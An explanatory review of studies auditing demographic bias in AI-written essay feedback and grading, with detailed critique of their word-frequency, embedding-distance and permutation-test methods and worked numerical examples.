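Suppose the comments for Black and White students each contain 50,000 words, and "powerful" appears 120 times in the first set and 60 times in the second. The word makes up 180 of the 100,000 words, or 0.18 per cent. If the prior is worth 10,000 words, α is 0.18 per cent of that, or 18. Then

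δ = ln(138 / 59,862) − ln(78 / 59,922) = 0.57

z = 0.57 / √(1/138 + 1/78) = 0.57 / 0.14 = 4.0

A z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level, and the score for "powerful" is well past that threshold. The table compares "powerful" with a very common word and a very rare one, also using invented counts.

| Word | Black label | White label | Log-odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
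| the | 3,000 | 2,900 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| powerful | 120 | 60 | 0.57 | 4.0 |
| heroic | 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

"The" has the largest difference in counts and "heroic" the largest ratio, but only "powerful" has a significant z-score.

Tan and colleagues ran this comparison separately for each model. They kept significant words that appeared at least 30 times, and removed function words and words about the essay topics, such as "alien". Monroe and colleagues warn that removing function words can discard meaning, since "her" matters in a debate about abortion. Tan and colleagues evidently kept some pronouns, because "we" and "our" are among their results. Among the words significant in more than one model, they merged near-synonyms and kept the 20 with the highest z-scores for each label. They then read comments containing these words and agreed on an interpretation through discussion.

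### What each label changed

The table gives a few words from each list.

| Label | Compared with | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | experience, powerful, systemic, our | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | family, cultural, English, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
| Asian | White | respect, culture, academic, mindful | evidence, claim, vague, confusing |
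| Female | Male | love, empathy, feel, we | specific, explain, claim, data |
| English learner | No description | spelling, tense, plural, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, strong |
| Learning disability | No description | let's, easier, shorter, great | reasoning, analysis, compelling, vague |
| Low achievement | High achievement | should, error, unclear, proofread | consider, compelling, nuanced, potential |
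| Unmotivated | Motivated | let's, great, love, start | nuanced, structure, academic, grammatical |

Some of the comments these words came from are hard to defend. GPT-3.5 suggested that a girl write about how community service could "benefit girls like us". GPT-4o advised an Asian student to capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail". GPT-3.5 said that the "cultural background" of a student labelled Hispanic might affect how they saw the discovery on Mars. Comments for White students more often discouraged writing in the first person and asked for evidence, while those for Black students more often praised personal experience and suggested adding more of it.

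Tan and colleagues conclude that many of the labels produced positive feedback bias and feedback withholding, the two patterns that Harber and Croft found in people. Positive feedback bias is plausible for several labels, since "great" is on the lists for the Black, learning disability and low motivation labels, and "excellent" is also on the list for the Black label. However, the models did not go easier on every disadvantaged group, since low achievers got more disapproving comments and English learners got more corrections.

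Word frequencies are weaker evidence of withholding. Suppose a set of comments contains 100 words, five of them about evidence. If the model adds 25 words of encouragement and changes nothing else, the share of words about evidence falls from 5 to 4 per cent, even though the student gets the same advice. Showing that a model withheld criticism would require counting the criticisms in each set of comments.

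The lists also contradict part of Tan and colleagues' interpretation that the models assumed limited English in Black, Hispanic and Asian students as well as in English learners. The words "English", "vocabulary" and "verb" support this for Hispanic students, but "grammar", "spelling", "correct" and "formal" were all less common under the Black label than under the White one. Only "polished" points the other way. If anything, the models were more lenient about Black students' mechanics as well as their arguments, whereas Harber's evaluators were lenient only about content. The lists also conflict with Sparks's report that unmotivated students got more basic corrections, since "correct" and "grammatical" were less common in those students' feedback.

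### How much of the feedback changed

A word list shows which words changed but not how much of the feedback they account for. Tan and colleagues therefore calculated the concentration of each list in each set of comments:

C = 100 × (occurrences of the 20 listed words) / (all words, excluding function words and topic words)

If a set of comments has 200 such words and four of them are on the Black list, its concentration for that list is 2 per cent. The researchers used a regression to estimate how each label changed the concentration from its baseline, controlling for the essay's score, the student's real characteristics, the topic and the model.

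| Word list | Baseline (%) | Change under that label (points) | Change under the comparison label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.04 | +1.87 | +0.35 (White) |
| Hispanic | 1.71 | +2.01 | +0.31 (White) |
| Asian | 2.45 | +1.44 | +0.32 (White) |
| Female | 6.08 | +0.58 | −0.35 (male) |
| English learner | 4.91 | +3.83 | none |
| Learning disability | 3.26 | +3.33 | none |
| Low achievement | 10.61 | +2.37 | −4.25 (high achievement) |
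| Unmotivated | 5.80 | +4.26 | +0.96 (motivated) |

The Black label raised the share of words from the Black list by 1.87 percentage points from a base of 1.04 per cent, an increase of 180 per cent. The White label raised the same share by 0.35 points, so part of the increase came from mentioning race at all. A fairer comparison is between the two labels, and words on the Black list were roughly twice as common in comments for Black students (about 2.9 per cent) as in those for White students (1.4 per cent). The difference is one or two words per 100 countable words.

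Even so, the labels often had about ten times as much effect on these words as the essay's quality or the real student's background. The comparison covers only words chosen because their use varied with the labels, so it does not mean that the writing had little effect on the comments overall.

When the researchers replaced the labels with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. Black names raised the concentration of words from the Black list, and names that were not White or not male slightly raised the concentration of words from the lists for learning disability and low motivation. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports a similar contrast in self-descriptions of imaginary people, which contained fewer stereotyped words when the prompt used a name instead of stating the group. Most teachers would give a model at most a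 name, so the large effects of the labels probably overstate what happens when they paste in an essay. The label effects are more relevant to software that draws on school records.

### Words chosen and measured on the same comments

Tan and colleagues chose the 20 words that best distinguished two sets of comments, then measured how much more often those words appeared in one set than in the other. Because they used the same comments for both steps, they were certain to find some difference. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018) warn in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* that this practice can lead even careful researchers to mistake noise for an effect.

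A simple calculation shows the rough size of the problem. Suppose the labels had no effect, and the comments under each label used 1,000 different words about 300 times each. Any 20 of them would make up 2 per cent of the total. By chance, the 20 words with the largest surplus under one label would still appear about 59 more times each under that label than under the other. Measured on the same comments, those 20 words would show a gap in concentration of about 0.4 points, which would disappear on new comments.

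The gap between the Black and White labels is much larger, at 1.5 points. Few words would be significant in more than one model by chance. Chance would also tend to select words that happened to be scarce under the White label, which would push the White figure below the baseline, but that figure was above it. The selection therefore probably exaggerates the racial differences but did not create them.

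The gender result is less certain. The gap is only 0.9 points, and the words are more common, so chance alone can produce larger gaps. The male figure was below the baseline, but this would be true whether the difference was real or came from the selection.

Egami and colleagues recommend choosing the measure on one part of the data and estimating the effect on the rest. Here, the researchers could have chosen the words from comments on 300 essays and measured their concentration in comments on the other 300. Cheng and colleagues used a similar split for one of their checks, training a classifier to recognise the group from 80 per cent of the self-descriptions and testing it on the remaining 20 per cent, where it was 96 per cent accurate for GPT-4. A classifier that could identify the label the model had received from unseen comments would show, without a word list, that the label affected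 the comments.

Tan and colleagues did something close to a split when they analysed the two essay topics separately. For learning needs and motivation, 63 to 72 per cent of the top words were the same for both topics. For race and gender, the overlap was only 24 to 38 per cent, or about five to eight words in 20. They point out that many of the other words were near-synonyms. But the low overlap suggests that the lists for race and gender depend heavily on what the students wrote about, so an essay on another subject might produce a different list. The test with names is somewhat reassuring, because the models wrote new comments for it and words from the Black list still appeared more often under Black names.

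A list also needs an accurate description. Egami and colleagues note that researchers are often tempted to give a specific measure a very general label. Tan and colleagues call the language for low achievers a "pedagogy of disapproval" and find that it makes up 10.6 per cent of the baseline comments. The list includes "unclear" and "error", but also "good", "please", "support" and "explain", which any teacher might use in friendly advice. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, recommend having people label documents to check claims about how the documents differ. Here, readers who did not know the student's label could rate how disapproving each comment was.

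### Words that come in clusters

The z-score assumes that every word in the comments is an independent observation, but words tend to repeat within a text. Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give an example from 409 works of British fiction, in which male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times. Standard tests that treat every word as independent give a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by men came from a single book, and a t-test that treats each book as one observation gives a p-value of 0.44.

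Comments on essays can have the same problem. If an essay is missing one apostrophe, a model's comments on it may mention apostrophes five times. If "powerful" always appeared in groups of three in the earlier example, the standard error would be about 1.7 times as large and the z-score would drop from 4.0 to 2.3.

The matched design has the opposite effect to clustering. An essay with missing apostrophes will attract comments about apostrophes under both labels, so comparing each essay with itself removes some of the variation. The z-score ignores both clustering and matching, and the two errors may partly cancel out. A better test would calculate the difference in a word's frequency between the two labels for each essay and then analyse those 600 differences, as in the paired analysis of scores.

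Clustering is less of a concern for the concentration results, because each set of comments is one observation in the regression. The estimate for the Black label is more than 30 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, although the standard error does not account for how the researchers chose the words.

### A prompt that asks about needs

The models had instructions to address the student's needs, and the label was the only information they had about the student. A model might reasonably treat "The student is Hispanic" as a hint about those needs, since nothing else in the prompt explained why it was there. Sparks makes the related point that a language model treats everything in a prompt as relevant, whereas a teacher can ignore a Spanish-sounding name. The experiments on teachers show that they don't always ignore such names, but a teacher can at least ask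 why someone has mentioned a student's race.

Both racial labels came with the same instruction, so the instruction cannot explain why the comments for Black and White students differed. However, the audit shows how models personalise feedback when prompted to, and some of the difference might disappear if the prompt asked only for comments on the essay. Researchers could test this by running each label with and without the phrase about needs. A third version could state that the description came from a school record and might not be relevant.

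The invitation is realistic for some products, because companies advertise personalised feedback. Tan and colleagues point out that AI tools connected to a school's learning-management system may get access to details that no teacher would type in, such as a student's language status or past grades.

### When should feedback depend on the student?

Teachers are supposed to adapt to their students, but an audit usually treats any difference in feedback between labels as a fault. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that adapting may be better than "pedagogical 'blindness'" as long as the approach is explicit and someone is accountable for it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue more generally that fairness sometimes requires treating groups differently. They separate differences in treatment based on facts, such as an American law that drafts only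 men, from those based on values and those based on mere correlations.

An English learner designation describes a student's education and may indicate a need for fuller explanations of grammar. Race and gender are at most correlated with such needs. A Hispanic student may have spoken English from birth, and if the essay contains grammatical errors, the model can detect them without information about the student's ethnicity. The case for equal comments is therefore much stronger for race and gender than for learning needs.

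Even a relevant label doesn't justify every change. Extra help with verb tenses may be useful to an English learner, but not if it replaces advice about evidence and reasoning, which the word list suggests may have happened. "Learning disability" covers a wide range of difficulties, and many students who have one don't need shorter sentences. On the other hand, the audit attached these labels to all 600 essays regardless of who wrote them, so corrections that seem excessive for a fluent writer might suit a real English learner. The audit also did not measure whether the comments affected how much students learned.

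The argument for adapting feedback to race comes from culturally responsive teaching, which holds that students engage more when teachers acknowledge their identities and experiences. Tan and colleagues cite a survey in which teachers wanted AI systems to do this. But The Hechinger Report quotes Tanya Baker, director of the nonprofit National Writing Project, who worries that Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better. Encouraging a student to draw on personal experience might be good advice for a letter about community service, but if so, it is also good advice for a White student who wrote the same letter.

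Tan (2026), in *The Linguistic Biases in Personalized Automated Writing Feedback*, bases the distinction on what the teacher knows. A teacher may lead with encouragement, or mention a student's culture, because of something they know about the student. A model that has only a label applies the same pattern to everyone with that label. This objection is stronger than an objection to personalisation in general, and it would also apply to a teacher who relied on the label alone.

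Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she gives the tool her rubric and a specific goal, for example that a student who usually writes one to three sentences should try to write four or five. She leaves out students' backgrounds and would not use motivation, which can change from one assignment to the next. The prompt then includes the student's need, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a group the student belongs to. This should work for many learning needs, though a teacher has to identify the need first.

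Developers could also have the model decide whether a description is relevant before it writes feedback. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) tested a similar procedure on fairness questions. Models did significantly better when they identified the relevant differences between groups before making a decision than when they did both at once. The researchers think that models otherwise fall back on treating everyone the same. The Stanford models had the opposite problem, perhaps because the requests for feedback didn't mention fairness, so the procedure would need to be tested on essays.

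Tan recommends that teachers review AI comments before students see them, though The Hechinger Report notes that this would slow down a tool whose appeal is its speed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that, in a study of educators who work with multilingual learners, teachers saw potential in automated feedback but worried about bias related to language and disability, and thought human involvement essential. A teacher who reviews comments can catch a remark about "girls like us", but may see nothing wrong with a comment that only praises a student's experience and doesn't ask for evidence, because the teacher can't see what the model would have written for another student.

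## A gender audit that measured the distance between comments

The Stanford word lists depended on which words the researchers selected. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, compared whole comments instead. They converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far the embeddings moved when the gender in an essay or a prompt changed. Replacing male words with female ones shifted the comments of all six models, but the reverse shifted none. The shift probably isn't random variation, but it may reflect the essays and the method of measurement more than bias.

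### Swapped words and a named student

For the audit, the researchers picked 600 essays that contained gendered words from a public collection of about 24,000 argumentative essays by students. The topics included driverless cars and the exploration of Venus. Some of the models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were newer than those in the Stanford audit, though their developers have since released successors.

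In the first experiment, gender appeared only in the essay. The researchers used a list of 192 word pairs, mostly pronouns, family terms and occupations, to change male words to female ones in 300 essays and female words to male ones in the other 300. They then checked the results by hand. "All he cares about is Seagoing Cowboys" became "All she cares about is Seagoing Cowgirls", and a woman who fixes her hair in a driverless car became a man. Gendered words made up 0.84 per cent of the text, or about three words in a 350-word essay.

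Most of these words describe someone other than the student. A boy can write about his mother, for example, so the swap mainly tests whether a model's comments change with the gender of the people in an essay, rather than the gender of its writer. Du and colleagues cite research showing that students often choose examples that match their own gender. That makes the words a weak cue to the writer's gender, but a model could react to them without inferring anything about the student.

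In the second experiment, the essay stayed the same while the prompt's description of the student changed. Each of the 600 essays appeared with each of three descriptions: John at an all-boys school ("his"), Emily at an all-girls school ("her"), and Alex at a mixed school ("their").

As a check on random variation, each model also commented a second time on 300 of the original essays.

### From a comment to a distance

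OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model turned each comment into 3,072 numbers, which one can picture as the coordinates of an arrow. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine distance measures the difference in direction between two arrows, u and v:

cosine distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖u‖ is the length of the arrow u. The distance is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

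Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a model commented on the original and swapped versions of two essays.

| Comment on | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Driverless cars, original | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Driverless cars, swapped | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Venus, original | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Venus, swapped | (−0.8, 0.6) |

All four arrows have length 1. The distance between the two comments on driverless cars is 1 − (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.04. The distance between the comments on the two original essays is 1 − (0.8 × −0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 1.

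Du and colleagues also measured Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows, and took its agreement with cosine distance as a sign that the results were robust. But the two measures could hardly have disagreed, because OpenAI's embeddings all have length 1, and the Euclidean distance between arrows of that length is √(2 × cosine distance).

### The permutation test

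A model rarely writes the same comment twice, so there will be some distance between two comments even if the prompt hasn't changed. A permutation test estimates how much distance to expect by chance. Du and colleagues describe theirs as follows:

1. Measure the distance between the two comments on each essay and take the average.
2. Put the comments on both versions into one pool, shuffle them and split them into two equal groups.
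3. Pair up the comments in the new groups and average the distances again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 5,000 times.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of shuffles whose average lies at least as far from the mean of all the shuffles as the original average does.

Borchers and Shou (2025) had used a similar procedure in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* to test whether a model's tutoring advice changed when they removed information, such as the student's mistakes, from the prompt.

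The table gives the gap between the original and shuffled averages, with the published effect size, d, in brackets where the gap was significant.

| Model | Male words to female | Female words to male | John against Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0094 (0.26) | −0.0002 | 0.0070 (0.20) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0091 (0.28) | −0.0013 | 0.0164 (0.62) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0084 (0.29) | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
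| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.0076 (0.28) | −0.0002 | −0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0107 (0.29) | −0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0075 (0.27) | −0.0003 | 0.0295 (1.19) |

All the significant gaps have p-values below 0.001. Du and colleagues conclude that gender bias is deeply embedded in the models, and suggest that the DeepSeek models and Gemini may have safeguards that make them ignore a stated gender but not gendered words in an essay.

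### Which comments did the test compare?

Because the test shuffles comments across essays, comments on the same essay should look unusually close together even if the gendered words had a real effect. In the two-dimensional example, the average distance between comments on the same essay is 0.04. A shuffle can pair the four comments in three equally likely ways. One restores the original pairs, and the other two pair each comment on cars with a comment on Venus, for an average distance of 1. The mean over all shuffles is therefore 0.68. In Borchers and Shou's study, the matched comments were closer than the shuffled ones in 12 of 15 comparisons.

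The gender audit did not show this pattern. When GPT-5 mini commented twice on the same unaltered essays, the average distance between comments was 0.1610 before shuffling and 0.1612 after. For the other five models, the two figures were also within 0.0003 of each other. Taken literally, this means that two comments on the same essay were about as far apart as comments on different essays, which is hard to believe if one essay is about Venus and the other about cowboys. Shuffling only within each essay can't explain the figures either. As Du and colleagues point out, swapping the labels of two comments doesn't change the distance between them, so every shuffle would give exactly the same average.

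The figures would make sense if the researchers had averaged the distances between every comment in one group and every comment in the other. With 300 essays, that makes 90,000 pairs, only 300 of which are comments on the same essay. Suppose comments on the same essay are 0.06 apart and comments on different essays are 0.16 apart. The average is 0.16 − 0.10 × 300/90,000, or 0.15967. Shuffling puts both comments on about half of the essays in the same group, which leaves 150 same-essay pairs between the groups and raises the average to 0.15983. The gap rounds to −0.0002, the same as GPT-5 mini's and close to five of the six female-to-male results. With 600 essays, the gap would be about −0.0001, close to the results for the three models that did not respond to the student's stated gender.

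This explanation is a guess based on the published numbers. It holds only if comments on different essays are fairly similar, which is possible if a model's feedback is formulaic. The team has published its code, which should settle whether the explanation is right.

If the guess is right, the audit compared the average comments of the two groups, so it could detect only a shift that was consistent across essays. A swap that made comments warmer on some essays and colder on others might have looked like no effect. A consistent shift is still worth finding. Random variation is unlikely to explain the gaps of 0.0075 to 0.0107 for the male-to-female swaps, because the gaps in the rerun check were at most 0.0003.

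The effect sizes in the rerun check are also confusing. Borchers and Shou report values below 0.02 in the text, but their table lists −2.28 for GPT-5 mini and −1.81 for GPT-4o mini. They calculated the effect size, d, by dividing by the standard deviation of the shuffled averages, so a d of about 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. The p-values for these two models, 0.036 and 0.058, roughly fit that definition, so their effect sizes probably use a different standard deviation from the rest of the table and don't indicate large effects. Three of the six reruns were significant at the 5 per cent level although the prompt had not changed, which is a reason to pay more attention to the size of the gaps than to their p-values.

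A better test would collect several comments on each version of each essay. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test of this kind. It measures how similar a model's responses to the original prompt are to each other and to its responses to the changed prompt, then shuffles all the responses and repeats the comparison. Applied to the essays, every shuffle would compare comments on the same essay. With five comments on each version, the ten comments could be divided into two labelled groups of five in 252 ways, all equally likely if the gendered words had no effect.

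The researchers could run a simpler check on the existing data. For the 300 essays with a rerun, they could compare the original comment's distance from the comment on the swapped essay with its distance from the rerun comment.

### Two directions, two sets of essays

Only male-to-female swaps shifted the comments. Du and colleagues relate this to earlier evidence that language models treat male as the default. But the model receives one version of an essay with "he" and another with "she", with no indication of which one the student wrote. Because the distance between two comments is the same in both directions, changing the female version of the same essay to the male one would have produced the same result, apart from random variation.

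The difference between the directions must therefore come from the essays, since the researchers used one set of 300 for the male-to-female swaps and a different set for the female-to-male ones. The sets may have differed in topic, number of gendered words and how natural the swapped versions sounded. For example, the seagoing cowboys were men who looked after livestock on relief ships after the Second World War, so changing the phrase to "Seagoing Cowgirls" makes an essay inaccurate. A model that reacts to the odd phrase isn't necessarily biased.

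Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, discuss this problem for software that detects abusive comments. They swap identity words and check whether the software's rating changes, but note that some swaps also change the meaning. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so the two sentences don't need the same rating. An audit can leave such cases out. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, excludes pregnancy and other conditions for which changing the patient's sex would be implausible.

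The results were similar across models, which also suggests that the cause lies outside them. The male-to-female gaps were all between 0.0075 and 0.0107, although the models came from four companies and varied greatly in size. By contrast, when the prompt stated the student's gender, the gaps ranged from about zero to 0.0295. Models trained on similar text could share a bias, but not necessarily to the same degree. All the models received the same swapped essays, and the same embedding model measured all their comments.

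### Words that the comments repeat

Feedback often repeats words from the essay, so two comments can give the same advice and still have different embeddings. One comment on a swapped essay read, "I can see that you're passionate about the Seagoing Cowgirls". The comment on the original essay might have been the same except for the word "Cowboys".

In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) show how large this effect can be. They replaced the names of people and countries in summaries of films and books, leaving the plots unchanged. With the same OpenAI embedding model that the gender audit used, versions of the same summary were on average 0.22 apart for films and about 0.20 for books. Comments in the gender audit's rerun check were 0.15 to 0.21 apart. Changing a few pronouns would probably have a smaller effect than renaming a whole cast, but the gap to be explained is only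 about 0.01.

In one of their examples, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. The embedding model rated this story closer to one in which Alejandro eats the bird than to one in which Jelani feeds it, so changing the name increased the distance more than reversing the ending did.

Du and colleagues argue that their shuffling accounts for quoted text because it draws on comments on all the essays. That may be true of quotations that are the same in both versions, but the gendered words differ between the two groups by design, so shuffling can't remove their effect.

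Manchanda and Shivaswamy solved the problem by deleting names before they calculated the embeddings. An auditor could likewise replace "he", "she", "cowboy" and "cowgirl" in the comments with neutral words. If the gap remained, something else in the feedback must have changed. The auditor could also swap the gendered words in the comments on the original essays and measure how far this alone moves the embeddings.

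The choice of embedding model may matter too. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) found that these models tend to associate "nurse" with women and "CEO" with men, but that the associations vary between models. Repeating the measurement with several models would show how much the results depend on the choice.

A final control could be to replace three ordinary words that have nothing to do with gender in the essays with synonyms. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing demographic swaps with edits that preserve the meaning of the text. It added such edits to an earlier experiment, and they had effects matching four of the five significant demographic effects.

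### John, Emily and Alex

The second experiment signalled the student's gender more clearly, but it combined a name, a pronoun and a type of school. A model might respond to the all-girls school rather than to the name Emily, and comparisons with Alex also change the school from single-sex to mixed. *EQUITRIAGE* shows how to separate such cues. Its main test changes both the patient's gender and first name, and an additional test changes only the gender, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male".

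The names may also have affected the embeddings directly. A comment that begins "Well done, Emily" will have a different embedding from the same comment addressed to John. If some models usually address the student by name and others don't, this could explain why three models produced clear gaps and three produced none.

The comments for Alex fit this explanation. If the models had treated gender as a scale with Alex in the middle, Alex's comments should have fallen between John's and Emily's. Cosine distance grows with the square of a small shift, so a point halfway between John and Emily would be only a quarter of the full distance from each. For Llama 3 8B, the distance between John and Emily was 0.0295, so Alex should have been about 0.007 from each, but was 0.0234 from John and 0.0205 from Emily. GPT-4o mini's results were similar. The three students' comments were about equally far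 apart, as they would be if each contained a different name. The mixed school or the word "their" could have had the same effect, but deleting the names and recalculating the embeddings would quickly test the explanation.

### More supportive or more controlling?

The distance between two comments shows only that they differ, not which is better for the student. It can also miss important differences. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found that embeddings often place a sentence close to its negation. In one example, none of nine embedding models rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as closer to a paraphrase than to its negation. Cao did not test OpenAI's embedding model, but if it also places "your argument is convincing" close to "your argument is not convincing", the lack of a gap for Gemini and the DeepSeek models does not show that John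 and Emily got equally favourable comments.

Du and colleagues therefore read examples of the comments and analysed the language in 50 samples from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. They counted supportive expressions that leave the student a choice, such as "you could explore", and controlling ones, such as "you must". The table gives some of the results per 100 words.

| Measure | Model | Cue | Male | Female | Neutral |
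|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive expressions | GPT-4o mini | Stated | 28.0 | 27.1 | 25.5 |
| Academic words | GPT-4o mini | Stated | 5.40 | 5.10 | 5.15 |
| First-person pronouns | GPT-4o mini | Stated | 0.08 | 0.16 | not given |
| Academic words | Llama 3 8B | Words in essay | 7.95 | 7.70 | none |
| Second-person pronouns | Llama 3 8B | Words in essay | 8.54 | 15.78 | none |

The researchers conclude that male students received more support for their independence and female students more direct instructions, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". The counts are weak evidence for this, because the rate of supportive expressions was only 3 per cent higher for John than for Emily and the paper reports no test of the difference. Alex had the lowest rate, and the gap between Alex and Emily was larger than the gap between Emily and John. A rate of 28 per 100 words also seems too high for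 phrases like "you could explore", so the unit may be wrong.

The selection of comments probably also exaggerates the differences. The two models were among those with the clearest gaps, and the researchers chose comments from parts of the data where the groups had separated. The Stanford word lists had a similar problem. A random sample would better show what a typical student receives.

The difference in second-person pronouns is much larger. In the published excerpts, Llama addressed the student directly when the essay had female words ("Your essay is a delightful and engaging account") but wrote about "the student" when the essay had male words. This may be a real difference in warmth, and it resembles the Stanford audit's results for girls and the kinder comments women received in Jampol and Zayas's experiment.

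The prompt asked the model to help generate feedback on students' essays but didn't make clear whether a teacher or the student would read it. Llama may have addressed the teacher in some runs and the student in others, regardless of the gendered words. Counting "you" in all 300 pairs of comments and in the reruns would show whether those words affected whom it addressed.

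## Grading when only writing style signals identity

Students' writing style can signal their background even when a school removes their names before a language model marks their essays. A missing article may suggest that a student grew up speaking another language, and a turn of phrase may point to a region or an ethnic group. Unlike a name, these implicit cues are part of the work the model has to mark, so the school can't remove them.

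Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested how much GPT-4o could infer about writers from 5,592 essays in PERSUADE, the collection that the Stanford audit used. GPT-4o guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker for nearly every essay and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Always answering "native" would have been more accurate, because 90 per cent of the writers were native speakers. But on the one topic where a quarter of the writers were non-native, GPT-4o was right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for always answering "native", so it did pick up a signal. It guessed the writer's gender for only 8 per cent of essays and was right for 92 per cent of those.

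On one topic, the model must have mistaken at least 150 of the 770 native speakers for non-native ones. If a model marks down prose that seems foreign, some native speakers will also lose marks.

### Correct answers in the wrong style

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, Python programming and argumentative writing. They then made three further versions of each answer, intended to differ only in style. One had spelling and grammar errors, one was informal ("u gotta subtract 5 from both sides") and one had non-native phrasing ("2x is becoming 8"). Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded every version from 1 to 10, with instructions to judge only whether the content was correct and not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or non-standard English.

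Both models penalised the rewritten essays anyway. The table gives the average loss compared with the original essay, with the published effect size, d.

| Essay rewritten with | Llama: points lost | d | Qwen: points lost | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 4.25 | 1.20 | 2.29 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.92 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 1.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

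The losses are large, but d makes them look larger because Jadhav and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences, which hardly varied. Non-native phrasing lowered Qwen's grades by fewer points than informal language did, but it has the higher d. The published figures imply that 18 of the 20 essays with non-native phrasing lost exactly one point and the other two lost none. Llama's d of 4.25 likewise implies that at least 16 of the 20 informal essays lost exactly two points. If the original essays' scores had a standard deviation of one point, dividing by that instead would give an effect size of 1.9.

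Twenty essays are enough to establish such a consistent loss, but too few to show how widely the result applies. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Llama's 1.90-point loss is about 1.7 to 2.1 points. The researchers wrote all the answers and did not adjust the rewrites to match how students really write, so if they exaggerated the slang, it could affect all 20 essays.

In maths and programming, only one of the twelve comparisons was significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in Qwen's maths grades. The lack of other significant differences is limited evidence of fairness. The models gave most maths answers nearly full marks, which could hide small penalties. Llama graded informal maths answers 0.35 points lower on average, with a confidence interval for the loss from about −0.3 to 1.0, so a penalty of nearly a point remains possible. The programming differences are closer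 to zero, but a Python function contains little prose to rewrite.

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that telling a model to ignore style doesn't work. The instructions didn't remove the penalty, but they may have reduced it. Every prompt contained them, so there are no results without them for comparison. The instructions are also hard to follow when grading an argumentative essay, which has no correct answer. A grader who judges only its content still has to decide how convincing it is, and that depends partly on the wording.

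### Newer models and cleaner rewrites

A larger experiment with newer models found almost no penalty for non-native style when the grammar was correct. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 research papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper twice, once in a style typical of native writers and once in a style typical of non-native writers, keeping both versions grammatical. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the versions separately. The average ratings were almost identical, and no model significantly preferred either style.

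The researchers also checked that the two styles differed enough for a biased reviewer to notice. When they told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, those models preferred the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. Since these models could tell the styles apart, the lack of a preference under the ordinary prompt suggests that actual errors, such as misused articles, may have caused much of the penalty for non-native phrasing in the earlier test, though that test also used different models and a different task.

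Confident wording made much more difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confidently worded version higher for 40 per cent of papers and the cautious version higher for 6 per cent. Only the confident version scored above the acceptance threshold for 21 per cent of papers, and only the cautious version did for 2.8 per cent.

Most of this effect seems to be a penalty for hedging, although Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe it as a reward for confident rhetoric. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers, and all six models rated them below the originals. Only two models rated the confident versions significantly above the originals. Native and non-native writers tend to hedge differently, so the penalty could affect them unequally. However, hedging changes content as well as style, because "the treatment may work" claims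 less than "the treatment works".

### Real essays without names

Rewritten answers are artificial, so other researchers have had models mark real essays and compared the scores with human ones. A gap between groups is hard to interpret without human scores for the same work. Carú and Calderón (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness Audit of an AI Tool for Student Assessment*, found that a model marking work by 55 Chilean engineering students gave women an average of 5.82 out of 7 and men 6.61, although it was not given the students' gender. The gap was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the women's work may have differed from the men's.

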